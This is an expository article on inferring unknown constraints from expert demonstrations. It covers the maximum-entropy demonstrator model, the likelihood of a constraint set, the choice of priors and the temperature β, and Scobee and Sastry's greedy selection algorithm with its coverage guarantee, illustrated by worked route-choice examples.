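# Inferring constraints by maximum likelihood from a maximum-entropy demonstrator

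## The problem: a known reward and unknown prohibitions

In constraint inference, a problem in machine learning and robotics, an observer watches an expert perform a task, knows what the expert wants to achieve, and tries to work out what the expert must avoid. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a cartoon. Two bridges lead to a goal, and an agent earns more reward the sooner it arrives. The expert takes the upper bridge, which is the longer route, because a lion sits on the lower one. The simulator in which a new agent trains has no lion, so an agent that only maximises reward learns to take the lower bridge and meets the lion in the real world. An observer who compares the expert's route with the reward can see that the expert gave up reward, and can infer that something must be wrong with the lower bridge without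 knowing what it is.

### Decision processes, forwards and backwards

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a distribution over starting states, transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), which give the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function r(s,a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever route led there. A policy π assigns a probability to each action in each state. Running a policy from the start to the end of an episode produces a trajectory τ, a sequence of states and actions, with total reward

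R(τ) = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ),

where the discount factor γ is at most 1 and, when it is smaller, makes later reward count for less.

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined inverse reinforcement learning as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour because it makes every policy optimal. Scobee and Sastry (2019) recount in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that much of the work on the subject has gone into extra assumptions that single out one reward.

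*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) distinguishes inverse constraint learning from inverse reinforcement learning. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from expert demonstrations and assumes that the expert has no constraints. Inverse constraint learning uses the same kind of demonstrations to infer the constraints, taking the reward as known.

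### Forbidden pairs, costs and budgets

Scobee and Sastry define a constraint as a set of state-action pairs that violate some specification of the real system. Forbidding a state means forbidding every pair that contains it, and forbidding an action means forbidding it in every state. One can also forbid a feature, a property that many pairs share, such as being on grass. The full constraint set C is a union of such sets.

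Imposing C on a decision process removes from each state the actions that C forbids there. If this leaves a state with no actions, no valid trajectory can pass through it, so in a deterministic process the actions that lead into it must also be removed. This may leave other states without actions, so the removal is repeated until nothing changes. For example, forbidding the last cell of a one-way corridor closes the whole corridor.

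Reinforcement learning has a more general formalism for restricted behaviour, the constrained Markov decision process, which Anwar and colleagues take from work by Altman in 1999. It adds a cost function c(s,a), never negative, and a budget α. With c(τ) = Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) for the total cost of a trajectory, the agent's problem becomes

maximise E[R(τ)] subject to E[c(τ)] ≤ α,

where both expectations run over the trajectories that the policy produces.

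If the budget α is 0, a policy can never produce a pair with positive cost, because any chance of doing so would make the expected cost positive. This is a hard constraint, and C is the set of pairs with positive cost. If α is above 0, the constraint is soft. For example, if crossing a lawn costs 1, the budget is 0.1 and there is no discounting, a policy that crosses the lawn in only one episode out of ten is within budget. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a soft constraint even allows pairs whose cost far exceeds the budget, as long as the policy reaches them rarely enough.

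The likelihood methods began with hard constraints. Anwar and colleagues also use them, arguing that safety rules and physical laws are often hard. That seems right for the physical limits set by walls and engines, but less so for rules that careful people occasionally break.

### What the observer has, and what is missing

The observer starts with a nominal model, a decision process with the correct states, actions and transitions but without the unknown constraints. Scobee and Sastry's method requires explicit transition probabilities, while Anwar and colleagues' method needs only a simulator. The observer also has the reward function and a set D of N demonstrations from an expert who respected the constraints. The observer must infer C, the set of prohibitions that, when added to the nominal model, would lead us to expect demonstrations like those in D from an expert.

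Treating the reward as known is a strong assumption. Liu and colleagues justify it on the grounds that it removes an ambiguity, since many combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations. For example, a person who walks round a lawn may be obeying a sign or may like the view from the path. Anwar and colleagues defend the assumption on more practical grounds. They argue that most tasks have the form "do this while not doing these other things", and that the "do this" part is often easy to write down. A designer can express a car's travel time in one line but can hardly list everything that human drivers avoid doing on the way. However, if the stated reward leaves out something the expert cares about, the method can only account for the difference through C, so it treats a preference as a prohibition.

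Scobee and Sastry distinguish two kinds of nominal model, and C means something different in each. A generic model is deliberately too permissive. Their example is a model of cars in general, which allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car on a particular road may stay below 100 km/h because of a speed limit and below 4 m/s² because its engine can't accelerate it any faster. Here C contains the constraints that narrow the general model to this car on this road, and the reward can be equally generic, such as minimising the time to the goal. C doesn't record which constraints are legal and which are physical, so someone who fits a stronger engine can't tell from C alone that they should keep the speed limit and drop the acceleration limit.

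A baseline model, by contrast, describes a specific system at a time when people understood it well, so C describes what has changed since. Scobee and Sastry learned a reward from recordings of people walking through an empty space, using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, and then looked for a new obstacle in later recordings. The "known" reward is therefore itself an estimate, and errors in it could produce spurious constraints. But it comes from people moving through the same space, which is probably a better source than a designer's guess.

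### Why a prohibition and not a penalty

In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) give several reasons to treat what the expert seems to avoid as a constraint rather than add a penalty for it to the reward. A constraint can be easier to interpret than a cost function. A person with a map can check a list of forbidden cells, while a penalty of 3.7 means little without the rest of the reward. A constraint is also strict. An autonomous car "absolutely must avoid collision", in their words, and should not weigh a collision against arriving early. Scobee and Sastry make the same point about pedestrians.

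The literature most often justifies learning constraints by their reuse across tasks. Chou and colleagues observe that a car should keep away from the scene of an accident wherever it is going, so a constraint learned on one task should apply to others. Liu and colleagues give an example of why a penalty might not transfer in the same way. The shortest path to a goal passes through a certain state and earns 10, the second-shortest avoids that state and earns 9, and the expert always takes the second. An observer can explain this choice by either a prohibition on the state or a penalty of slightly more than 1. A penalty of 1.5, for example, lowers the short path's reward to 8.5. In a new environment where the longer path earns only 8, an agent with that penalty takes the short path through the state, while an agent with the prohibition still avoids it.

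The example is correct, but its penalty is barely large enough, and a penalty of 100 would still have worked after the move. However, if the expert always takes the best path, any penalty above 1 fits the demonstrations equally well, so the observer has no grounds for choosing 100 over 1.5. Liu and colleagues also discuss work by Hugessen and colleagues (2024), who explored learning the penalised reward directly and maximising it without constrained optimisation. This makes training more stable, but Liu and colleagues argue that it generalises less well, and that turning the penalty back into a constraint requires finding the optimal weight on the cost, which is as hard as solving the original constrained problem.

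A more awkward difficulty with reuse is that a learned constraint may depend on the transition dynamics. The prohibition in Liu and colleagues' example does not, but *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that constraints learned from demonstrations generally do, because they approximate the backward reachable tube (the states from which failure has become unavoidable) rather than the set of failures. For example, a car travelling fast a short distance from a wall has not crashed yet, but no competent driver is ever in that position, so the learned constraint forbids it. The same position might be harmless for a car with better brakes. The deletion procedure for hard constraints explicitly has the same effect when it removes the actions that lead into emptied states. As a possible remedy, the paper proposes collecting demonstrations under varied dynamics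 and keeping only what all the learned constraints share.

Readability, strictness and reuse are so far only the authors' reasons for wanting constraints, and whether an inferred C has any of these properties has to be tested by experiment. Anwar and colleagues do report that their constraints transfer to agents with other bodies and other rewards.

### Trajectories the expert did not take

Chou and colleagues developed the method that came just before the likelihood approach. They write the task as minimising a cost, which is the same as maximising reward with the sign reversed. An optimal expert who could have taken a better trajectory would have taken it. Any trajectory that has the same start and goal as the demonstration, respects the known dynamics and control limits, and has a higher reward must therefore break some unknown constraint.

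The method finds trajectories better than the demonstrated ones by hit-and-run sampling, which starts from a trajectory in the set of better ones, picks a random direction, moves a random distance along it without leaving the set, and repeats. The space is then divided into cells, each with a variable that is 1 if the cell is forbidden and 0 if it is allowed. The variables must add up to 0 along every demonstrated trajectory and to at least 1 along every better trajectory that the expert passed over. An integer program (an optimisation over whole-number variables) finds an assignment that meets these conditions.

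A long rejected trajectory shows only that at least one of its many cells is forbidden, so Chou and colleagues hold most of the demonstration fixed and vary a short stretch of it. If only one point has moved and the result is better, that point must be forbidden. To test whether a cell is certain to be forbidden, they assume it is allowed and check whether the solver can still satisfy every condition. If it cannot, the cell is forbidden in every consistent solution.

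They tested this on a 5×5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden region by counting how many of the 2²⁵ (about 33.5 million) possible forbidden sets remained after each demonstration. One demonstration leaves 262,144 sets if the observer uses only the fact that the visited cells are allowed, and 11,648 if the observer also uses the better trajectories that the demonstrator did not take. After four demonstrations the counts are 256 and 3. More demonstrations of this kind cannot reduce the count below 3, because at least one of two remaining cells is forbidden and no task on this grid offers a better trajectory through just one of them. The method also cannot identify forbidden states deep inside a large forbidden region. Chou and colleagues prove that, for a system that moves in discrete steps, all the states that can be identified as forbidden with certainty lie in an outer shell no thicker than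 the distance the system can cover in one step.

The argument also depends heavily on the expert being optimal. If the expert's cost may exceed the best possible by a fraction δ, a slightly cheaper trajectory may be a legal one that the expert missed. Only trajectories that cost less than the demonstrated cost divided by 1+δ must then violate a constraint, and if δ is large there may be hardly any. When Chou and colleagues tested people steering a simulated car, they instead assigned each trajectory a probability of being unsafe. The probability was one for trajectories below 90% of the demonstrated cost, and fell linearly to zero as the cost rose to the demonstrated level. This was a sensible adjustment, but the linear form was an assumption and was not based on a model of how people choose their routes.

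Later work kept this idea. Chou and colleagues called the grid their method's largest shortcoming because it scales poorly to constraints with many dimensions. A follow-up, *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2019), turned to constraints described by parameters and no longer required dynamics in closed form. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) fitted a model of the dynamics to the expert's data and used it to generate higher-reward variants of the demonstrations, so nobody has to carry out an unsafe trajectory to learn from it.

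The 2018 method lacks a principled way to choose among the forbidden sets that remain. It lets the user supply a function that scores them, and in several experiments Chou and colleagues used one that favours smooth regions by penalising neighbouring cells with different values. Scobee and Sastry object that this leaves open where the scoring function should come from. The objection is fair, because smoothness is a reasonable guess about the shape of an obstacle but isn't based on how the expert behaved. They instead assume that the expert picks each permitted trajectory with a probability exponential in its reward, and they prefer the constraints under which the recorded trajectories are most probable.

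## The demonstrator model and the likelihood of a constraint

The exponential rule comes from a study of taxi drivers. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) describes each route by its feature counts, such as the miles of motorway and the number of hard left turns, and defines the route's reward as a weighted sum of those counts. The aim was to find the weights that explain the routes the drivers took. Drivers aren't perfectly consistent, so the model had to be a probability distribution over routes rather than a single best route.

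### Why the probabilities are exponential

Ziebart and colleagues required the distribution to have the same average feature counts as the drivers' routes. Abbeel and Ng had shown earlier that a learner who matches these averages earns as much reward as the expert, whatever the true weights are. However, many distributions match them, and most of these favour some routes over others without support from the data. Ziebart and colleagues therefore chose the distribution with the highest entropy, H(P) = −Σ P(τ) log P(τ), which increases as P spreads more evenly over the routes.

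When the observer already knows the reward, the model only has to match the expert's average reward. For example, suppose three routes have rewards of −4, −5 and −6, and the expert earns −5 on average. The expert might always take the middle route, alternate between the best and the worst, or take all three equally often. These patterns have entropies of 0, 0.69 and 1.10, so the maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third.

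In general, one maximises H(P) subject to two conditions: the probabilities add up to 1, and the average reward equals the expert's. With a Lagrange multiplier for each condition, μ for the sum and β for the reward, setting the derivative with respect to P(τ) to zero gives

−log P(τ) − 1 + μ + βR(τ) = 0,

and therefore

P(τ) = exp(βR(τ)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(βR(τ′)).

The sum Z, known as the partition function, runs over all feasible trajectories. Infeasible trajectories have probability 0.

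The multiplier β measures how closely the expert optimises the reward. A trajectory that earns one unit more reward than another is e^β times as probable, which is 1.6 times at β = 0.5, 2.7 times at β = 1 and 7.4 times at β = 2. At β = 0 all feasible trajectories are equally probable. As β goes to infinity, all the probability moves to the best trajectories. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) explains that in this limit an observer learns that the expert's choice earns at least as much as every available alternative. Chou and colleagues assumed this about their optimal demonstrators.

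Anwar and colleagues show that the same formula maximises E[R(τ)] + H(P)/β, so 1/β is the reward the expert would give up for one unit of entropy. People don't deliberately give up reward to act randomly, so it is more natural to treat β as a summary of their mistakes. Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021), in *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*, instead attribute the randomness to the observer's uncertainty about the expert's reward. The formula is the same under either interpretation, but the interpretation affects how much evidence several demonstrations provide.

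### How well the model fits real routes

Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on GPS recordings of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who drove over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. They learned the weights from a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403. In 53.0% of these trips, the model's most probable route shared at least 90% of its distance with the route the driver took. A model that assigns probabilities to each turn separately matched the driver's route this closely in 50.4% of trips, and choosing the fastest route by expected travel time did so in 43.1%. The average log probability of the drivers' routes was −6.85 under the maximum-entropy model and −7.91 under the turn-by-turn model, so the maximum-entropy model typically gave a driver's route almost three times the probability.

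The improvement in prediction is modest, but the difference between the two models matters for inferring constraints. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good paths from A to B, two of which share their first stretch before they split. The turn-by-turn model gives 50% to the path that branches off at once and 25% to each of the others, and it gives different probabilities for the journey back. The maximum-entropy model gives each path a probability of one third in both directions. With turn-by-turn probabilities, the evidence that a path is closed would depend on where the road forks.

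Normalising over whole trajectories has its own problem, because many poor routes can add up to a large probability. If a direct route has reward −4 and a hundred detours have reward −8 each, the model at β = 1 gives a detour a 65% probability on each trip, though no sensible driver would detour that often. If a driver goes direct on five trips out of five, then under the model this is evidence that the detours are closed. Ziebart and colleagues summed only over a fixed class of reasonably good paths, which made the computation faster and limited the number of routes with loops. Scobee and Sastry sum over every feasible trajectory up to a maximum length, so the taxi results support their version only indirectly.

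### The likelihood of the demonstrations

A constraint set C makes some trajectories infeasible and leaves the rewards of the others unchanged. The remaining trajectories keep their relative probabilities, and only the partition function shrinks, to

Z(C) = Σ exp(βR(τ)) over the trajectories that contain no pair in C.

If the N demonstrations τ₁, …, τ_N are independent, the probability of seeing all of them is the product of their separate probabilities:

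P(D|C) = exp(βR(τ₁)) × … × exp(βR(τ_N)) / Z(C)^N

if every demonstration respects C, and 0 otherwise. A single demonstration that contains a forbidden pair therefore rules C out completely, however many others respect it.

The numerator is the same for every constraint set that survives. As Liu and colleagues note, this step requires that the demonstrations are valid and the observer knows the reward. C then affects the likelihood only through Z(C), so the most likely C is the one with the smallest Z(C).

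It is easier to think about this in terms of probabilities. Let m(C) be the probability, in the model without C, that a trajectory would break C. This is the eliminated mass, and because every trajectory contributes to Z in proportion to its probability,

Z(C) = Z(∅) × (1 − m(C)),

where Z(∅) is the partition function without added constraints. The most likely C is therefore the one that eliminates the most probability without forbidding anything in the demonstrations. It removes the trajectories that the model most expected and the expert never took.

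Dividing the likelihood with C by the likelihood without it and taking logarithms gives the gain:

log P(D|C) − log P(D|∅) = −N log(1 − m(C)).

A constraint that eliminates 1% of the probability raises the log-likelihood by about 0.01 per demonstration, one that eliminates half raises it by 0.69, and one that eliminates 99% raises it by 4.6. An unconstrained expert would avoid C by chance in all N demonstrations with probability (1 − m(C))^N, and the total gain is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the observer has already accepted some constraints, the same formula applies to the next one, with m computed in the model that includes them. If the demonstrations have different starts or goals, each has its own eliminated mass, and the total gain is the sum of their individual gains.

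Stocking and colleagues write Z(C) in the last line of their likelihood, where they appear to mean Z(C)^N. This doesn't change which C is best, but it would give fifty demonstrations no more weight than one.

### An example, and what happens when β is wrong

Suppose that a driver has two routes to work, with rewards −4 and −6, and takes the worse one on all five recorded days. At β = 1, an unconstrained driver would take the worse route with probability

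e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶) = 0.119.

Forbidding the better route eliminates its probability of 0.881, so the log-likelihood of the five trips increases by −5 log 0.119 = 10.6 nats (the unit of natural logarithms). The trips are about 42,000 times as probable if the better route is closed as if it is open.

The same five trips give very different results at other values of β. The last column of the table shows the opposite case, where the driver takes the better route every day and the observer considers whether the worse one is closed.

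| β | Probability of the worse route | Gain from forbidding the better route, after five trips on the worse | Gain from forbidding the worse route, after five trips on the better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.269 | 6.6 nats | 1.6 nats |
| 1 | 0.119 | 10.6 nats | 0.6 nats |
| 2 | 0.018 | 20.1 nats | 0.1 nats |

If β is too high, the model gives ordinary mistakes very little probability, so it exaggerates the evidence for a constraint when the expert takes a bad route. When β is too low, bad routes are fairly probable under the model, so their absence from the demonstrations counts as evidence that they are closed, although a competent driver would have avoided them anyway.

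To turn a gain into a probability, the observer needs a prior. Stocking and colleagues consider the case where the only question is whether one particular constraint exists. If its prior probability is p, Bayes' rule gives

P(C|D) = p / (p + (1 − m)^N (1 − p)).

(Their printed version has a minus sign in the denominator where Bayes' rule requires a plus.) With a prior of 1 in 1,000 that the better route is closed, five trips on the worse route raise the probability to 42% at β = 0.5, to 98% at β = 1 and to more than 99.99% at β = 2. So an observer who knows β only to within a factor of two may be unable to tell whether the better route is more likely closed than open.

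A wrong β can also change which constraint ranks best. Suppose the driver always takes a route with reward −6, and one candidate constraint closes a single route with reward −4 while another closes three routes with reward −5 each. At β = 1, closing the three routes ranks higher because it eliminates 49% of the probability mass, against 45% for closing the single route. At β = 2, closing the single route ranks higher, with 70% against 29%.

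Scobee and Sastry leave β out of their formulas because the reward can absorb it. The algebra is correct, since β and R(τ) appear only as a product, but the units of the reward then determine how rational the expert is in the model. If the reward is minus the travel time, the rewards of two routes that are two minutes apart differ by 2 in minutes and by 120 in seconds. The modelled driver sometimes takes the slower route when the unit is minutes, but almost never does when it is seconds. A designer who writes down "minimise the time to the goal" has usually not considered that the choice of unit has this effect.

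The best solution is to fit the scale to data. Ziebart and colleagues have no separate β because their learned weights already include it. Scobee and Sastry learned their pedestrians' reward by the same method, so the learned reward came with an estimate of the scale, which a hand-written reward lacks. Anwar and colleagues keep β in their derivation, but they list 1/β as 0 in every experiment, which corresponds to an expert who never makes mistakes.

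### Forbidding everything the expert did not do

Adding a pair to C can only remove terms from Z(C), so it never lowers the likelihood unless a demonstration contains that pair. Scobee and Sastry point out that if C can be any set of state-action pairs, the likelihood is therefore highest when C contains every pair that does not appear in the demonstrations. If our driver had a hundred other routes to work, this solution would mark them all as closed. The five recorded trips would then each have probability 1, the highest possible. But an agent trained under such a C could only repeat or recombine pieces of the demonstrations, and the observer would not have learned which routes are closed and which are merely slow.

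The same problem exists in a milder form with any list of candidates. Each candidate that the demonstrations respect has a gain of at least zero, and usually a little more, so the likelihood alone never gives a reason to stop adding constraints, and that reason has to come from the prior. Scobee and Sastry assume a uniform prior over the permitted constraint sets, so the choice of which sets to permit is very important. They discuss three ways to avoid the trivial solution.

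One option is to allow only a library of plausible constraints, which amounts to a prior that is uniform over the library and zero elsewhere. This works well if someone knows what the constraints could look like. For example, Scobee and Sastry cite earlier work that used reachability theory, the study of which states a system can be driven into, to compute a family of likely unsafe sets. However, using a uniform prior over candidates of different sizes can favour the larger ones. Stocking and colleagues recommend candidates of equal size, because a larger region can "explain away" more of the expert's suboptimal behaviour. If the library contains both a single cell and a block of four that includes it, and no demonstration enters the block, the single cell can never have the higher likelihood.

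Another option is to subtract a penalty λ from the log-likelihood for each basic constraint in C, where a basic constraint forbids one state, action or feature. This is equivalent to a prior proportional to exp(−λ|C|), where |C| is the number of basic constraints, under which each basic constraint exists independently with probability 1/(1 + e^λ). If that probability is 1 in 1,000, λ is 6.9 nats. In the example with two routes, closing the better route is then accepted at β = 1, where the gain is 10.6 nats, and narrowly rejected at β = 0.5, where it is 6.6. Scobee and Sastry object to the amount of computation the search requires. A 9×9 grid with eight actions has 89 single-state and single-action constraints, which can be combined in about 6 × 10²⁶ ways.

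Anwar and colleagues also apply a kind of size penalty to a neural network that gives each pair a value between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). The penalty grows as the network's values for whole trajectories fall below 1, but it covers only the demonstrations and the trajectories that the current policy produces. Forbidding a region that appears in neither does not increase the penalty, so it protects less against forbidding unseen places than a true prior on the size of C would.

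Scobee and Sastry add one basic constraint at a time, always the one with the most eliminated mass, until the improvement falls below a threshold. At each step the prior is uniform over single constraints, and the threshold acts as a penalty. They measure the improvement by the fall in KL divergence, which quantifies how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the demonstrations. This fall is the gain divided by N, or −log(1 − m). They prefer a threshold of 0.1, which corresponds to a penalty of λ = 0.1 × N and means that they add a constraint only if it eliminates more than 9.5% of the current probability.

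A penalty that grows with the amount of data is a strange prior. If a constraint eliminates 5% of the probability and 1,000 demonstrations all respect it, the probability that an unconstrained expert would have done so by chance is about 5 × 10⁻²³, yet the threshold rejects the constraint. This caution may be useful in practice, since the model of the expert is only approximate and large samples can make small errors in it look significant. But a fixed penalty per constraint is easier to justify, because it has the same meaning however many demonstrations there are. Adding constraints one at a time and stopping when the gain falls below λ also avoids most of the computation in the search.

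Zhang and colleagues, who work outside the likelihood framework, avoid the problem because they use only higher-reward variants of the demonstrations as examples of forbidden behaviour. They therefore don't forbid a place just because the expert never visited it, if going there would have given the expert no advantage.

### The assumptions behind the formula

The gain depends on the reward as well as on β. If the observer's reward of −6 leaves out something the driver likes about the second route, the 10.6 nats reflect that error rather than evidence for a closure.

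The formula also assumes deterministic transitions, so that choosing actions is the same as choosing a trajectory. For random transitions, Ziebart and colleagues multiply the exponential by the probabilities of the transitions along the trajectory, which they present as an approximation when randomness has little effect on behaviour. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2020) later derived the same formula without the approximation, as the distribution closest to the transition dynamics (in KL divergence) among those that match the expert's feature counts. The derivation is sound, but the formula still treats the outcomes of random transitions as something the expert can choose. If an action leads to a reward of +2 or −2 with equal chance, the formula at β = 1 gives the +2 outcome a probability of 98%. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference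 from Stochastic Demonstrations* (2021) replaces the formula with a model based on causal entropy, in which the expert has to act before knowing how the transitions will turn out.

Multiplying the probabilities of the demonstrations assumes that the demonstrations are independent. If the driver chose a route once and then kept to it out of habit, the five trips provide closer to 2.1 nats of evidence than 10.6. The problem is worse if the model's randomness represents the observer's uncertainty about the reward, as Stocking and colleagues suggest, because an error in the reward is the same on every trip and doesn't average out. The product also uses one reward and one β for all demonstrators. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, observe that existing methods typically assume a single expert or several experts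 with identical objectives.

The model assumes that no demonstration violates a true constraint. If one driver in a thousand crosses a closed bridge, the likelihood of the constraint "the bridge is closed" is zero, whatever the other 999 do. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method may then learn a less restrictive set of constraints, and they suggest relaxing the assumption when nobody has sorted the demonstrations into successes and failures.

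The list of candidates must also include a constraint close to the true one. Suppose lorry drivers avoid a bridge only when they carry a heavy load, and each candidate on the list closes one stretch of road to everyone. If all the recorded lorries were heavily loaded, closing the bridge to everyone may have the highest likelihood on the list, and the observer would then keep empty lorries off the bridge too.

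## Greedy selection over states, actions and features

In 2020, Scobee and Sastry presented an algorithm at the machine-learning conference ICLR for choosing constraints from such a list. Their list has one candidate for each state, each action and each feature.

### One scale for states, actions and features

In Scobee and Sastry's decision process, each state-action pair produces k features, which are non-negative numbers such as the distance moved or the amount of grass crossed. They turn each feature into an indicator, which is 1 if the feature is positive and 0 otherwise. They also add an indicator for each state and each action, which is 1 for every pair that contains that state or action. This gives k + |S| + |A| indicators, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Candidate constraint i forbids every pair for which indicator i is 1.

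The test environment is a 9×9 grid with eight possible moves and three features, so it has 81 + 8 + 3 = 92 indicators. Every move produces one of the features, distance, so every demonstration contains it and the algorithm can never forbid it.

The eliminated mass of a cell, a move or a patch of grass is the probability that a trajectory touches its indicator at least once. One ranking can therefore include all three, which Scobee and Sastry consider an improvement on earlier methods. But the ranking still favors broad candidates, as the likelihood does. If no demonstration touches a green cell, the algorithm will forbid all green cells before it forbids any single one, even if only one is really closed.

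Indicators also discard a feature's magnitude. If speed is a feature, its indicator is 1 whenever the car moves, so forbidding it would forbid driving. To express a limit of 100 km/h as one candidate, the designer has to supply a feature that is positive only above 100 km/h. Otherwise the algorithm has to rule out each speed above the limit as a separate state candidate, and it may stop before it has ruled them all out.

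### States with no action left

When the algorithm adds a candidate to C, it also deletes the actions that lead to a state with no action left, as in the one-way corridor example. This assumes that the expert knows the constraints and where each action leads.

With random transitions, an expert can end up in such a state by bad luck. In their appendix, Scobee and Sastry suggest handling this case by assuming that whoever chose the demonstrations left out the failed attempts. If an action has a 20% chance of leading into a dead end, a fifth of its uses will then be missing from the recordings. They remove the dead end from the action's possible outcomes, rescale the probabilities of the other outcomes to add up to 1, and reduce the action's expected frequency in the recordings accordingly. They stress that these changes describe the selected recordings and not the real system, where the action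 is as risky as before. The treatment would be wrong for recordings from a camera that captures everyone who passes, including those who get stuck.

### Counting trajectories instead of visits

To find the eliminated masses, the algorithm first needs a policy that produces trajectories with the maximum-entropy probabilities. It gets this from the backward pass that Ziebart and colleagues developed. Working back from the end of the episode, this pass computes V(s,t), the sum of exp(βR) over all the ways to continue from state s at time t. With deterministic transitions and no discounting, the recursion is

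V(s,t) = Σ exp(β r(s,a)) V(s′,t+1),

where the sum runs over the available actions and s′ is the state that action a leads to. The probability of each action is its share of this sum. The policy depends on time because a route that is still possible with ten steps left may be impossible with three.

Ziebart and colleagues also have a forward pass, which follows the policy from the start and calculates the expected number of times each feature occurs in a trajectory. Constraint inference instead needs the probability that a trajectory contains the feature at all, because that is how much probability forbidding the feature would eliminate. Suppose that 20% of trajectories pass through cell X and stay there for four steps, while 50% pass through cell Y for one step. The expected number of visits is 0.8 for X and 0.5 for Y, but forbidding X eliminates 20% of the probability and forbidding Y eliminates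 50%. The difference is even larger for actions. An unobstructed walker who crosses the 9×9 grid from left to right makes at least eight rightward moves, each either straight or diagonal, so the expected count for a single action can be well above 1, the maximum for a probability.

Scobee and Sastry therefore changed the forward pass so that each trajectory counts at most once per indicator. For each state and time it stores two kinds of quantity. D(s,t) is the probability that the agent is in state s at time t, and Fᵢ(s,t) is the probability that the agent is in s at time t and has already touched indicator i. At time 0, every Fᵢ is 0. If the agent takes action a in state s, the amount of probability that touches indicator i for the first time is

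Δᵢ(s,a,t) = φᵢ(s,a) × (D(s,t) − Fᵢ(s,t)),

where φᵢ(s,a) is the indicator. For example, suppose the agent is in cell X at time 5 with probability 0.25, and 0.15 of this comes from trajectories that visited X earlier. Then only the remaining 0.10 is new. The algorithm passes both quantities on to the next time step:

D(s′,t+1) = Σ D(s,t) π(a|s,t) P(s′|s,a)

Fᵢ(s′,t+1) = Σ (Fᵢ(s,t) + Δᵢ(s,a,t)) π(a|s,t) P(s′|s,a)

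Both sums run over all states s and actions a. At the end of the episode, the sum of Fᵢ over all states is the share of trajectories that ever touched indicator i, which is the eliminated mass of candidate i.

One forward pass computes the mass of every candidate. On the 9×9 grid, it updates 92 indicators for at most 648 state-action pairs, or about 60,000 values per time step. This is a small calculation, but it requires listing every state and knowing the transition probabilities.

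Scobee and Sastry suggest that the stored histories could also help with constraints that depend on the past, such as a rule that nobody may enter the kitchen after walking through mud. If "mud" is indicator i, then Fᵢ(kitchen,t) is the probability of being in the kitchen at time t having walked through mud. They leave this extension to future work.

### The greedy loop

The whole algorithm takes the nominal model, the list of candidates, the demonstrations and a threshold d, and works as follows:

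1. Start with an empty C.
2. Compute the policy and the eliminated masses for the model with the current C.
3. Discard every candidate that appears in a demonstration, and pick the one with the largest eliminated mass from the rest.
4. Calculate how much this candidate would reduce the KL divergence between the demonstrations and the model. If the reduction is d or less, stop without adding it.
5. Otherwise add the candidate to C and return to step 2.

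Suppose a driver has three routes to work, over a bridge with reward −4, through a tunnel with reward −5, and along a ring road with reward −6. The driver always takes the ring road. At β = 1, the nominal model gives the routes probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The algorithm first closes the bridge, which reduces the KL divergence by 1.09. After the algorithm recalculates, the tunnel has a probability of 0.731 because it is the better of the two remaining routes. Closing the tunnel reduces the divergence by a further 1.31. The algorithm then stops because nothing is left to eliminate.

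The recalculation matters a lot here, because closing the tunnel at the outset would have reduced the divergence by only 0.28. The bridge is so attractive that a driver who never uses the tunnel tells us little until we know that the bridge is closed.

Anwar and colleagues later described the algorithm as adding state-action pairs at each step, while Liu and colleagues described it as adding states. If the candidates are only state-action pairs or only states, the preference for broad candidates mostly disappears, but the algorithm can no longer explain many avoided cells with one feature.

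### Maximum coverage and the greedy bound

Choosing the best set of i constraints is a version of the maximum coverage problem, in which one chooses a fixed number of overlapping sets to cover as much total weight as possible. Here the elements are trajectories, each weighted by its probability in the nominal model, and each candidate constraint covers the trajectories it would forbid. Once candidates that contradict a demonstration are excluded, the rest can be combined freely, because a demonstration that violates none of them individually doesn't violate their union.

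The problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large instance in a reasonable time. The greedy method always takes the set that adds the most uncovered weight. Hochbaum and Pathria (1998), in *Analysis of the greedy approach in problems of maximum k‐coverage*, showed that it covers at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the weight that the best choice covers. Scobee and Sastry apply the more exact form of this result. After i steps, the mass that their algorithm has eliminated is at least

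1 − ((i−1)/i)ⁱ

times the mass that the best i constraints would eliminate.

Margonis (2017) gives a short proof in *Combinatorial Optimization*. Let z be the difference between the weight that the best i sets cover and the weight that the greedy method has covered so far. The best i sets contain uncovered weight of at least z, so at least one of them contains z/i or more. The greedy method takes a set that adds at least as much, so each step reduces the difference to at most (i−1)/i of its previous size. After i steps, the difference is at most ((i−1)/i)ⁱ of the best total.

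For one constraint, the guarantee is 100%, since the first step finds the best candidate. It falls to 75% for two constraints, 70% for three and 67% for six, and approaches 63% as the number grows. Margonis also cites Feige's 1998 result that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% in general unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. A more sophisticated search may do better on a particular grid, but it can't have a better general guarantee.

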